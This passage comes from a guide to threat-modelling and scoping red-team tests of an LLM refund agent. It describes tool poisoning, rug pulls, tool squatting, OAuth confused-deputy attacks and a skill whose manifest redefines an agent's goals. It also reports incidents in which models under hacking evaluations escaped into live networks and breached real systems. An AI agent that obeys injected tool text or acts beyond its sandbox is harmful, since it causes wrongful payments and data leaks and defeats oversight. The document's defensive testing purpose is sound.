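The shop could apply this by letting the assistant pay ordinary refunds up to the daily cap and asking an employee about the rest in batches. Requests that arrive overnight would wait until morning. Parkinson and colleagues advise building the explanation from facts held by trusted software, because an attacker may control what the agent says. The employee should therefore see the amount, the customer on the ticket and the customer on the order, all taken from the shop's database. Ordinary code can reject requests where the two names don't match before the employee sees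 them, leaving the employee to judge whether the kettle in the photograph is really cracked.

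## Agents whose tools and data sources are chosen while they run (from 2025)

The refund assistant's blast radius was easy to work out because the shop had written all five tools. Many newer agents have no fixed list and find tools while they work, so the set an assessor tests in June may differ from the one customers encounter in July.

Early tool-using models chose from a few functions that a developer supplied. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *AGENTAO*, describe a later system called Gorilla, which searched the documentation of many programming interfaces and so coped better when an interface changed. Agents now commonly get tools in these ways:

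- An MCP server is a program that offers tools to any agent that supports the protocol. Agents can find servers in a registry, such as the official one that the Model Context Protocol (2025) project launched in September 2025.
- Tool search gives the model one tool for finding others, so that thousands of descriptions don't have to fit in the context window at once.
- An agent can install a skill. *SkillProbe* (2026) explains that the agent then loads the package's instructions and scripts in stages, as the task requires.
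- An agent can call another agent as if it were a tool. The second agent may have tools of its own that the first agent's owner knows nothing about.

MCP and agent skills have spread quickly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites counts of 15,082 skills on one marketplace, 73,193 on the same marketplace a month later, and 238,180 across three platforms and GitHub by March 2026.

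### One connection, step by step

Suppose the shop uses several couriers and lets the refund assistant look for parcel-tracking tools in a public registry. The steps below follow the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol. This version removed the opening handshake, so an application can send any request without one (Model Context Protocol changelog, 2026).

| Step | What happens | What the shop takes on trust |
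|---|---|---|
| Search | The assistant searches the registry for parcel tracking and gets a list of servers | Each publisher's description of its own server |
| Discovery | The application may ask a server for its identity and features | The server's answer |
| Listing | The server returns each tool's name, description and arguments, which go into the context window | That the descriptions are accurate and contain no hostile instructions |
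| Call | The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments, and the application sends them to the server | That the server's operator uses the data only to track the parcel |
| Result | The server returns text, which also goes into the context window | That the text is true and harmless |
| Reuse | The application keeps the tool list for a time that the server suggests | That the tools still do what they did before |

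The registry does little to justify this trust. It checks that publishers control the names they use but leaves code scanning to others, according to Model Context Protocol's documentation. The protocol's *Moderation Policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The registry's maintainers remove malware when they learn of it, but they don't remove servers for having security vulnerabilities.

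A server can label a tool as read-only, but the label is only a hint, and a malicious server can attach it to a tool that deletes files. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025) also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but nobody at the shop could do that between midnight and 8 a.m.

### How a connector can attack the agent

The best-known attack is tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains instructions. For example, a tracking tool's description might say that the customer's full order history must go in the "notes" argument, and the model could easily treat this as ordinary documentation. The description enters the context window when the tools are listed, so it can influence the model even if the model never calls the tool.

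A tool can also change after someone has approved it, which security researchers call a rug pull. *ETDI* (2025) gives the example of a wallpaper tool that keeps its name and version number but starts uploading the user's financial documents. Applications typically don't fetch the tool's definition again to compare it with the approved one. *MCP-38* adds that an attacker may compromise a library the server depends on, in which case the definition wouldn't change.

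In tool squatting, an attacker publishes a look-alike of a trusted tool. The registry's name check offers limited protection, because anyone can buy a web domain that resembles a courier's, for example, and publish a server under it.

One connector can also influence how the model uses another, because all the descriptions share a context window. The tracking tool's description could include instructions on when to call `issue_refund`. Tools that are not malicious can also be unsafe in combination. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a server where one tool runs commands, except for dangerous ones such as deletion, and another writes files. An attacker can write the forbidden command into a file and then run the file. For this reason, the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) calls risk "a property of the session, not of any single server".

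A further attack requires no hostile text in the context window. Some MCP servers are proxies that connect many agent programs to another company's service. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains how a proxy can become a confused deputy:

1. The proxy uses one fixed identity with the other service, whichever program it is acting for.
2. An employee connects her usual program through the proxy and approves the access. The service saves a cookie in her browser to record her consent.
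3. An attacker registers his own program with the proxy and gives his own web address as the place to send authorization codes.
4. He sends the employee a link. When she clicks it, the service finds the cookie, sees the proxy's usual identity and skips the consent screen.
5. The code goes to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token that works with her access.

As with Hardy's compiler, the service checks the deputy's permission but cannot determine whom the deputy is acting for. The proxy can prevent this misuse by asking the employee to approve each program before it passes the request on. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* describes real servers with the same two-stage arrangement, where a single click could give an attacker the account. The July 2026 revision deprecated the automatic registration used in step 3, but servers can still support it. An assessor can test for the flaw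 by registering a second program and checking whether a new consent screen appears.

### What studies of real servers found

Zha and colleagues scanned the code of 10,121 MCP servers, which offered 90,200 tools. Their software, which combines an LLM with ordinary code analysis, reported 27,123 possible flaws, 31% of them in chains of tools. They then tried to reproduce 150 of the reports from 100 servers and confirmed 124. These included 19 of the 20 reports about chains, none of which they could reproduce by running only the final tool.

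The total counts reports, and one server can have many, so it doesn't show what share of servers are vulnerable. The scan also covered only chains within a single server, so it would have missed a dangerous combination of a tracking connector and the shop's own `lookup_order`.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) tested servers that were live on the internet. The researchers audited 414 of the 640 confirmed servers, and 68 of the vulnerabilities they found received entries in GitHub's public advisory system.

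The number of malicious servers is much harder to estimate. An early study found tool poisoning in 5% of servers, but *AgentBound* (2025) points out that this figure came from running one scanner on 73 servers, so it represents about four cases. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested the same scanner on 120 malicious servers built for the study, and the scanner flagged only four. It mainly examines tool descriptions, and most of the attacks were elsewhere. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a server is safe.

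### Malicious skills

Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from 0.16% to about 20%. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined 31,132 skills from two marketplaces and found high-severity patterns, which suggest malicious intent, in 5.2%. According to *SkillProbe*, 26.1% of the same skills had at least one vulnerability, and those with scripts were about twice as likely to have one. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) covered 98,380 skills but counted only those with confirmed malicious behaviour, and found 157, or 0.16%. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco report of more than 800 malicious skills in the public registry ClawHub, about 20% of its contents.

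The studies disagree mostly because they counted different things. Counting suspicious patterns can include harmless skills, while counting only confirmed behaviour misses attacks that didn't appear during the test. *Agent Skills in the Wild* also left out 7,353 skills because their repositories had been deleted, and malicious skills may well be overrepresented among them.

A high count doesn't necessarily mean many attackers, either. *MalSkillBench* (2026) analysed 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 used the same trick, telling the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. It attributes the pattern to a few large campaigns. ClawHub's 20% may therefore reflect one bad period on one site more than it reflects skills in general.

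One of the real packages, a skill named moltbookagent, uses its manifest (the file that describes the package) to redefine the agent's identity and goals. Ordinary malicious packages usually run harmful code when someone installs or imports them. A scanner that looked only for such code could miss this skill, because the attack is in the prose that the agent loads as instructions.

The shop couldn't rely on a skill's own list of permissions to limit the damage. *Beyond Maliciousness* notes that the list is optional and covers only the tools to be approved in advance, not everything the skill might do.

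### Modeling tools that nobody has chosen yet

When an agent chooses its tools while it runs, an analyst can list the classes of tools it might choose, since the specific tools aren't known in advance, and assume the worst case for each class. The shop then sets invariants, which are limits that must hold whatever the assistant connects to.

| Class of tool | Worst case to assume | Invariant for the refund assistant |
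|---|---|---|
| Sends data to another company | The company keeps and misuses everything it gets | The only data sent is a tracking number that matches the ticket's order |
| Returns text from outside the shop | An attacker wrote the text | Refunds go only to the ticket's customer and total at most $1,000 in any 24 hours |
| Changes money or records | The attacker chooses every argument | Only tools the shop has reviewed get credentials for this |
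| Runs code on the shop's machines | The code is malicious | The code runs in isolation, without credentials or network access |
| Calls another agent | The other agent can do all of the above | It gets no more data or authority than an unknown connector |

A parcel-tracking connector belongs to the first two classes. The shop should classify it by where the data goes and what access the connector gets, not by what its publisher says about it. Similarly, MCP's cautious default is for an application to treat an unlabeled tool as potentially destructive and in contact with outsiders.

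Ordinary software has to enforce each invariant at a place the shop controls, such as the code that pays refunds or a gateway for outgoing requests.

The shop also needs a dated inventory so that later readers know which connections the assessor tested. For each connector, the inventory should list the publisher, server address, version, the data it receives and any credential it holds. It should also include a hash of the tool definitions, a short code computed from their text that changes whenever the text does.

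A tool's behaviour can change while its version number and description stay the same, so the shop should save a few test inputs and their results as well as the version number. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a test in which researchers sent the same inputs to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools began to behave differently, although every server reported the same version throughout. The shop could also check a tool's behaviour before each use. When the researchers simulated a rug pull, such a check reduced corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%, but the agents completed fewer tasks.

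Not every change justifies a new threat model. These should reopen it:

- A connector belongs to a class that the analysis didn't cover.
- A tool definition's hash changes, or a saved test input gives an unexplained new result.
- A connector gets a new credential, operator or address.
- A tool gains an argument that can carry free text.
- Someone changes the code that enforces an invariant.

A second tracking connector with the same access wouldn't reopen the analysis, though it would still go in the inventory.

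### Agent-Sentry learns limits from past behaviour

All this depends on software being able to enforce the limits while an agent is running. Two research systems from 2026 tried to enforce them using provenance, the record of where each value in a tool call came from.

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, March 2026) learns what is normal from an agent's earlier runs. The system records whether each argument in a tool call came from the user's request, a trusted source or an untrusted one. A small classifier then compares the call with past patterns. If the result is unclear, the system checks the argument's value against a list from earlier legitimate runs. An LLM judges the few calls still unresolved.

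The team tested this on recorded runs of seven agents, with 3,299 legitimate runs and 2,081 successful attacks. It allowed 96.4% of the legitimate runs and blocked 96.8% of the attacks. At that rate, the shop would wrongly block about 11 of its 300 daily tickets, if one ticket counts as one run. The LLM had to judge only 3.1% of actions.

The results were worse on tasks from two older benchmarks that the system hadn't learned from. With the classifier, it allowed only 64.4% of legitimate runs while still blocking 90.9% of attacks, and the shop would lose about 107 tickets a day. With hand-written rules instead, it allowed 79.1% and blocked 95.0%, and the shop would lose about 63. The results were worse partly because these tasks used sequences of tools that the system hadn't encountered, and partly because their wording often left details such as account numbers for the agent to find in files.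 A newly found connector also creates unfamiliar sequences of tools, so these lower figures are probably the better guide for an agent that uses a registry.

On the older benchmarks, CaMeL again blocked almost every attack (99.3%) but allowed only 31.0% of legitimate runs.

Agent-Sentry also has weaknesses that would affect the shop. It trusts the user, but some of the shop's users make false claims about kettles. The model itself labels the source of each argument, and the system's checks can't catch every labeling error. Sequeira and Iqbal add that a fake invoice that looks entirely normal might get through.

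### AGATE enforces limits that the operator writes

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) starts from rules that the agent's operator declares in advance. An approval covers one tool call with its exact arguments, and by default it expires after 30 minutes or three uses. The system separately compares outgoing data with text and file paths the agent has read. No LLM takes part in the decision, and nothing the agent reads can create an approval.

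In one test, similar to the refund assistant example, an attacker had written in the agent's memory file that the user had approved certain refunds indefinitely. With no tools declared in advance, AGATE refused the refund call because a sentence in a file doesn't count as approval. If the operator had broadly permitted the refund tool, however, the call would have passed this check, and only the data comparison could have stopped it.

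That comparison can fail. In a mailbox-cleaning task, AGATE blocked a permanent deletion because the arguments matched untrusted text. The agent rewrote the arguments and tried again, and the second call reached the mock mail tool. Rewording or translating a text can defeat any check that looks for copied fragments.

AGATE also blocked at least one action in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Five of the eight blocked actions reused content legitimately, two happened to involve matching file names, and one broke the configured rule. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues didn't measure how many tasks failed as a result, or whether agents could finish legitimate work when the operator declared no tools.

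The main set of 252 runs with AGATE switched on covered 63 scenarios, but only 12 involved business tools such as refunds. AGATE could block actions on one of the two platforms but only record them on the other. The tool calls the attackers wanted appeared in 2 of the 12 scenarios on the platform with blocking and in all 12 on the other. The platforms differed in other ways, so these results don't measure how much blocking helped.

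Both systems give the shop a reason to write its invariants in terms of exact values. Code can reliably compare a refund's order number with the one on the ticket, or a total with $1,000, but it is much less reliable at deciding whether text derives from a customer's record. The shop should therefore send connectors only a tracking number, rather than free text that it would have to check for private data. It should also enforce the $1,000 cap in the refund code, since AGATE's spending limits apply to each approval separately and not to the overall total.

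### What the registry does to earlier conclusions

With a connector registry, several conclusions about the refund assistant no longer hold.

| Earlier conclusion | With a connector registry |
|---|---|
| The diagram shows every possible data flow | Fails, because the model can add a flow while handling a ticket |
| The list of untrusted sources is complete | Fails, because each connector adds descriptions, results and errors from new writers |
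| Ten pairs of tools are few enough to check by hand | Fails, because one server of average size would raise the number to 91 |
| Restricting `send_email` keeps customer records in the shop | Fails, because a connector's arguments can also carry data out |
| Six parties' consent covers the test | Fails, because each connector may belong to another company |
| Refunds total at most $1,000 in 24 hours | Holds, if no connector can pay refunds or obtain the payment key |
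| A refund must match the ticket's customer | Holds, if the refund code still checks this |

The 91 comes from the average of about nine tools per server in Zha and colleagues' scan, added to the shop's five.

The last two conclusions still hold because they concern code that the connectors can't change. The others described the whole set of tools, so they no longer apply once that set can grow. They could hold even then if the gateway blocked unapproved connections and restricted what the approved ones received.

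The registry also makes testing harder. The isolated test copy of the assistant can't reach outside servers, so the assessor has to build a mock connector for each class and make it as hostile as the threat model allows. A mock tracking server could return a poisoned description on the first day and a different tool under the same name on the second. The test would then cover servers that don't exist yet, if they fit one of the classes.

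### Does a finding about last month's tools still mean anything?

How long a finding stays valid depends on what it was about. A finding about the refund code holds until a programmer changes the code. But if 300 hostile emails failed while the assistant used a particular tracking connector, that result also depends on the connector's description and behaviour, either of which may have changed since the test.

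Connectors change often. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, compared versions of 515 servers and found that developers had modified or removed 54.6% of the original tools by the latest version. They also found that the share of monitored remote servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over 12 weeks.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed 19,099 servers in the official registry for 89 days. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed in some way, but only 3.3% changed their descriptions. If the shop had ten connectors picked at random, the chance that at least one entry would change within a month is

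$$1-(1-0.119)^{10}\approx 0.72$$

This covers only the registry's short entries. Bharti didn't observe the tools themselves, which can change while the entry stays the same.

Rechecking only the most active 5% of servers would have caught about 10% of the servers whose descriptions changed, even though that 5% produced 61% of all changes. Many of the missed servers were new, and most had no history of changing their descriptions. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and sweeping the whole catalogue periodically. The same approach would apply to the shop's live tool definitions.

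A simpler answer is a fixed allowlist of the only connectors the assistant may use. The official registry supports this by letting companies build private registries from its entries, using their own criteria. The shop deals with only a few couriers, so it would lose little by reviewing one connector for each. The assessor could then test the actual tools, and the shop could ask the tools' owners for consent.

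An allowlist also makes the agent more reliable. Liu and colleagues simulated realistic updates to MCP servers and found that task performance fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An unreviewed update can therefore make the assistant perform worse even without an attacker.

But a list of approved names doesn't prevent the tools from changing. A courier that runs its own server can change the code behind an approved name at any time. The shop can prevent this only by running a fixed copy itself, and then it has to install security updates. It still needs the invariants for every remote connector on the list.

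A short allowlist may make a general-purpose assistant much less useful. Its owner could instead let it read through any connector but limit credentials and irreversible actions to reviewed ones. Even a read-only connector receives the search terms, so private data would have to stay out of sessions that use unreviewed connectors.

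## Turning the threat model into a written scope in 2026

For its first assessment, the shop leaves out the connector registry and keeps the refund assistant's five original tools, so the scope can list each one. The planner already has a data flow diagram, a list of untrusted sources and a table of what an attacker could do with each tool. The next step is to turn these into a list of tests that the shop and the assessor can both sign.

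### The source-to-action matrix

An attacker needs a way to influence the agent and an action worth making it take. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls these a source and a sink, terms borrowed from older security engineering. The planner can pair sources with sinks in a table.

1. Write a row for each untrusted source and a column for each harmful action.
2. Cross out a pair only if code or permissions make it impossible. A model's habit of refusing isn't a good enough reason.
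3. Score the harm from 1 to 3, assuming that the attack works.
4. Score how easily an attacker can write to the source: 3 if anyone can, 2 if any customer can, and 1 if the text gets in only through someone else, such as an employee who quotes it.
5. Multiply the two scores and give the highest results the most testing.

For the refund assistant, wrongful refunds score 3 for harm because a hijacked agent could pay out $96,000 in a night. Leaked data also scores 3 because the shop can't undo the exposure of any of its 40,000 customer records. Deceptive emails score 2 because they cause harm only if the recipients believe them.

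| Source (ease) | Wrongful refund (3) | Private data leaves the shop (3) | Deceptive email from the shop (2) | Change an order's delivery address | Alter a help article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails to the support address (3) | 9 | 9 | 6 | Impossible | Impossible |
| Attachments (3) | 9 | 9 | 6 | Impossible | Impossible |
| Ticket body (2) | 6 | 6 | 4 | Impossible | Impossible |
| Past tickets (2) | 6 | 6 | 4 | Impossible | Impossible |
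| Customer-written order notes (2) | 6 | 6 | 4 | Impossible | Impossible |
| Help articles (1) | 3 | 3 | 2 | Impossible | Impossible |
| Error messages (1) | 3 | 3 | 2 | Impossible | Impossible |

None of the five tools can write to orders or articles, so 14 of the 35 pairs drop out. The other 21 stay because any text in the context window could influence any tool call, and the shop has no check between the text and the call. If the refund code checked that each order belonged to the ticket's customer, a hostile email could cause refunds only to customers with open tickets, and the harm score might fall to 2.

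The scores are rough judgements, and a 9 isn't three times as dangerous as a 3. Multiplying them probably underrates help articles, which are hard for an attacker to write to but can affect every ticket that retrieves them. These articles can also do harm by accident, and course slides from UT Austin include a stale file among the sources that can steer an agent. OWASP's *AI security testing* warns against dismissing serious outcomes because they seldom appear in tests, so low-scoring pairs should get fewer attempts rather than none.

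The matrix covers only harm that passes through the model, so the scope needs a separate line for ordinary software flaws, such as an outdated image library.

The scope should also allow for additions. OWASP's draft manual for testing generative AI has eight phases, according to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to it. Planning and scoping come first, and mapping inputs and trust boundaries comes third. As with PTES, an assessor who follows that order may sign a scope before anyone has drawn the diagram. The shop drew its diagram first, but the assessor may still find an eighth source, which would need a new row and both signatures.

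### Identifying what the assessor tested

A scope for an ordinary website lists its addresses. The scope for the refund assistant also has to list the exact model version, the system prompt version, and settings such as reasoning length and the filters around the model. OWASP advises testing with the same versions, prompts, tools and permissions as the live system.

These details can greatly change the result. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker targeting Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts without extra safeguards and 2.09% with them. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in its chat product's system prompt than through the API with no system prompt. Testing the model alone could therefore overstate the risk or, if the shop's own prompt makes unsafe behavior more likely, understate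 it.

### Attempts, tokens and planted data

An attack email that fails nine times may succeed on the tenth, so the scope has to specify the number of attempts. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gives results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Across five attacker goals, the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25. The goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files, so CAISI also recommends reporting each goal separately. For the shop, that means reporting a result for every cell of the matrix.

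Suppose the shop settles on ten attempts per attack.

| Matrix score | Pairs | Attacks per pair | Attempts per attack | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 25 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 4–6 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 1,100 |
| 2–3 | 6 | 5 | 10 | 300 |

Ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of revealing an attack that works 20% of the time, but only a 40% chance of revealing one that works 5% of the time. The report should therefore give the number of attempts wherever it records that none succeeded.

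The 2,400 attempts equal eight days of the assistant's normal traffic. Every tool call adds another full request. If an attempt takes six requests of about 10,000 tokens each, the attempts use 144 million tokens in total. The shop adds 72 million for ordinary tickets, goal-led work and repeats. OWASP recommends running the ordinary tickets first, because a control that never worked would otherwise look the same as one that failed under attack.

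Planted data makes a successful attack easier to recognise. Each invented customer record can contain a marker, such as a street name that appears nowhere else. If that street name appears in an email to a stranger, the assessor has proof of a leak. Hostile text should also enter by its normal route. For a help article, the assessor should save the text through a copy of the shop's editing software and check that `search_articles` returns it before testing whether the model follows its instructions. An assessor who pastes the text straight into the prompt would miss any fault or safeguard earlier in the route.

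### Test environment, stand-ins and stop conditions

Testing the live assistant could slow it down for customers, but a copy may give different results. Japan's AI Safety Institute raises both problems in its red teaming guide. The shop uses an isolated copy, and the scope names the person who checks that it is isolated.

That check might have prevented several incidents in 2026 during Anthropic's tests of its models' hacking skills. According to Android Authority, a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside evaluator, left the models with live internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company's database with several hundred rows of data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which Fortune (2026) reports was installed on 15 real systems. An internal model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. None of the affected organisations had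 noticed before Anthropic told them.

These were a different kind of test from the shop's, but the shop could make the same mistake if it and the assessor each assumed the other had closed the connection.

Stand-ins for real tools keep the test contained, and the scope should record what each one hides.

| Stand-in | What it hides |
|---|---|
| Mock payment tool | The payment company's fraud checks and real error messages |
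| Mock email tool | Bounced messages and the mail company's limits on sending |
| Copy of the mailbox | The spam filter that emails normally pass through |
| Invented customers | Odd or badly formatted text in real records |

Stop conditions are useful only if someone watches for them. Anthropic dates its earliest incidents to April, but staff did not begin reviewing the transcripts until 23 July, when they stopped all the company's cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a faster arrangement, in which a classifier looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape the test environment, then blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. The shop's firewall could do much the same by ending a test whenever the copy tries to contact an address that isn't on its list.

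Japan AISI also advises preparing for a real attack during the test, when employees may mistake it for the assessor's work. The assessor can reduce the confusion by putting a known marker in every test message.

### If the provider changes the model midway

If the provider replaced the model on the sixth day of a ten-day test, pooling the results would give an attack success rate that describes neither the old model nor the new one.

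Even if the shop uses a fixed model version, the assessor should log the model identifier from every response that includes one and repeat a few saved attacks each morning to check for unannounced changes. If the model does change, the assessor pauses, reruns the 1,000 highest-ranked attempts on the new version and reports the two sets of results separately. At 60,000 tokens an attempt, the rerun uses 60 million of the 72 million tokens in reserve. Results from handwritten tool calls remain valid because those calls don't involve the model.

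### Architecture-led and goal-led engagements

The matrix is an architecture-led plan, which starts with the system's parts and tests the routes between them. In a goal-led plan, the assessor starts with something an attacker wants and chooses the route to it. LevelBlue's *Two Approaches for Offensive Testing of AI Systems* compares the two and calls the goal-led one "threat-led".

| | Architecture-led | Goal-led |
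|---|---|---|
| Task for the refund assistant | Test each of the 21 pairs | Take $1,000 between midnight and 8 a.m. without anyone noticing |
| What the shop supplies | Diagrams, prompts, tool definitions and a walkthrough | Agreed goals, contacts for emergencies and employees who respond to alerts |
| What the report contains | Flaws in particular components, with repairs | An account of the attack, including what the shop detected or missed |
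| When it fits best | Before launch, or after a major redesign | Once the shop has fixed the basic flaws and wants to test its response |

A goal-led assessor may find attacks that combine separate cells of the matrix. For example, the surprise-refund scam needs both a refund and a deceptive email, which are in different cells. But if the assessor fails to reach the goal, the shop learns little about the routes that weren't tried.

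LevelBlue recommends doing the architecture-led test before the goal-led one. It sells both, so it benefits when customers buy two, but that sequence makes sense for the refund assistant. A goal-led assessor would quickly find that the refund code accepts any order, which the shop could have learned from an hour of reading the source code.

The two approaches need to handle alerts differently. Japan AISI suggests suppressing some alerts so that a test doesn't flood the logs. That is reasonable while the assessor works through the matrix, but the goal-led part tests whether anyone notices, so the isolated copy has to send its alerts to the employees who would normally receive them.

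### What scoping questions asked in 2024

*Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024), from the security assessment firm Schellman, lists six questions to settle before a test. None mentions tools or agents. The right-hand column adds questions that an agent's owner would now need to answer.

| What Schellman asked | What agents have added |
|---|---|
| Does the application use an established provider's API? | Which tools run on the provider's servers, and who can change the model version? |
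| Does the organisation host the model itself? | What files, commands and keys can the agent reach on that machine? |
| Did it train or fine-tune the model? | Does the agent save memories, and who can influence them? |
| What are the goals of the test? | Which tool calls would cause the worst harm, and how many could happen before anyone noticed? |
| How does the test fit the wider security strategy? | Which new tools or permissions require another test? |
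| What method will the testers use? | How many attempts will they make, and will they check the tool calls as well as the replies? |

The fourth question holds up best in 2026. Schellman tells owners to ask what the worst outcome would be and have the tester try to simulate it, which would lead the shop to the `issue_refund` tool even without a question about tools. The first question is weaker on its own because an owner could follow Schellman's advice for a hosted model, which is to protect API keys, handle output safely and monitor use to avoid a large bill, and still let a stranger's email trigger refunds.

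*AI pentest scoping playbook*, by the security practitioner devansh, contains a later list with separate groups of questions on plugins and autonomous agents. The questions about agents cover whether they can create other agents, whether their memory persists and whether anyone can shut them down. devansh wants every question answered before scoping begins. That seems excessive for the shop, which can't answer most of the questions about training data and doesn't need those answers to test its refund code.

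### Scopes that miss the harm

Testing only the chat box leaves out most of the matrix's rows. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* summarises OWASP's advice to buyers. The warning signs include vendors that focus on the model's output without testing tool calls, and vendors that sell ready-made jailbreak collections as original work.

The choice of software can narrow a test in the same way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined 23 red teaming resources and found that each tool is designed around a particular threat model. A tool that replays a fixed set of prompts can't adapt to the target. In CAISI's tests, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the best new attack written for the target model succeeded 81% of the time. The shop should therefore choose the tool after the matrix and leave time for the assessor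 to revise attacks. Some attacks should read like ordinary business mail, because OpenAI finds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 looked like a meeting follow-up and worked in half of the tests.

Another error is to exclude the connected systems where the harm would happen. devansh's template gives outside software providers as an example of what to exclude, which is sensible for the payment company's servers because the shop has no right to attack them. But someone filling in the template might also exclude `issue_refund` because it connects to those servers, and then nobody would test the payments. The scope should exclude the payment company's servers and explicitly include the shop's code, the payment key's permissions and a mock payment tool.

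Refusals can also make an application look safer than it is. If the assistant refuses all 500 of an assessor's requests for weapon instructions, it gets a perfect score, but the test hasn't covered refunds. A request for $180 back on a toaster looks like the assistant's normal work, so the model has much less reason to refuse it. A refusal in the final reply also doesn't prove that no refund went through earlier in the ticket, so the assessor should count successful attacks from the mock payment tool's log. OWASP likewise considers checks on downstream effects generally more effective than scanning the model's output.

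It is unclear how common these errors are. devansh writes that some consultants miss 80% of the attack surface but gives no data for the figure. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* warns buyers about superficial "jailbreak-only" offerings, which suggests that its contributors have encountered this problem, though the warning doesn't show how often it occurs.

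### Untested areas belong in the report

If a report lists only the flaws the assessor found, its reader can't tell a route that withstood 250 attempts from one that nobody tried. OWASP therefore advises agreeing on minimum coverage in advance and reporting whatever remains untested as a finding.

Before anyone knows the results, the scope should require the report to disclose any gaps. Schellman observes that most organisations' first reason for a test is that somebody has asked for a report. A company that wants a report to show its customers has an incentive to omit gaps, and an assessor who wants to be hired again may agree to it.

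The assessor can't list everything that wasn't tested, so the list needs a limit. It can cover the matrix, the stand-ins and any component on the diagram that the assessor didn't examine. Each entry should give the reason, the matrix score and a way to test the item. For example, the mock payment tool returns only messages that the shop's programmers wrote. The assessor would record the payment company's real error messages as untested, with a score of up to 3, and suggest asking that company for samples.

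### A one-page scope for the refund assistant

devansh recommends a scope document of 10 to 20 pages. The shop can fit the agreement on one page by attaching the diagram, the source list, the permissions table, the matrix and the other companies' consents. The dates and version names are invented, like the assistant.

| Entry | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Dates | 11–22 January 2027, ten working days |
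| Purpose | Find out whether outsiders' text can cause wrongful refunds, data leaks or deceptive emails |
| In scope | The 21 possible pairs in the matrix, the application code, the service account and payment key's permissions, and the software that processes attachments |
| Out of scope | Systems run by the model provider, payment company and mail company, apart from agreed requests to the model; the provider's safeguards against harmful content; real customers |
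| Access | A customer's view on day 1, then prompts, tool definitions, retrieval settings, traces, source code and permissions |
| Version under test | Model `example-model-2026-10-01`, system prompt version 14, all settings and filters copied from the live assistant |
| Environment | An isolated copy with mock payment and email tools. The shop's infrastructure lead confirms the isolation in writing before day 1 |
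| Test data | Invented customers and orders, each with a unique marker |
| Method | Days 1–8: the matrix and handwritten tool calls. Days 9–10: try to take $1,000 overnight without detection, with alerts on |
| Attempts | 2,400 for the matrix, 100 ordinary tickets and up to 100 goal-led attempts. Half the attacks by ticket run over several messages |
| Token limit | 216 million, including 60 million in reserve for a model change |
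| What counts as success | A logged refund that breaks the shop's policy, a marker sent to the wrong person, or a logged email that deceives its recipient |
| Stop at once if | Real customer data appears, the copy contacts an unlisted address, the provider warns the shop about its account, the live assistant slows down, or a real attack begins |
| Who can restart | The shop's head of security, in writing |
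| If the model changes | Pause, rerun the 1,000 highest-ranked attempts and report each version separately |
| Urgent flaws | Telephone the shop's head of security the same day |
| Report | Successes and attempts for every pair, steps to reproduce each flaw, and a list of everything untested |
| After the test | The assessor deletes the shop's data within 30 days and retests the repairs once |
| Changes to this scope | Only with both signatures |
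| Signed | The director responsible for the mailbox, customer database and payments; the lead assessor |
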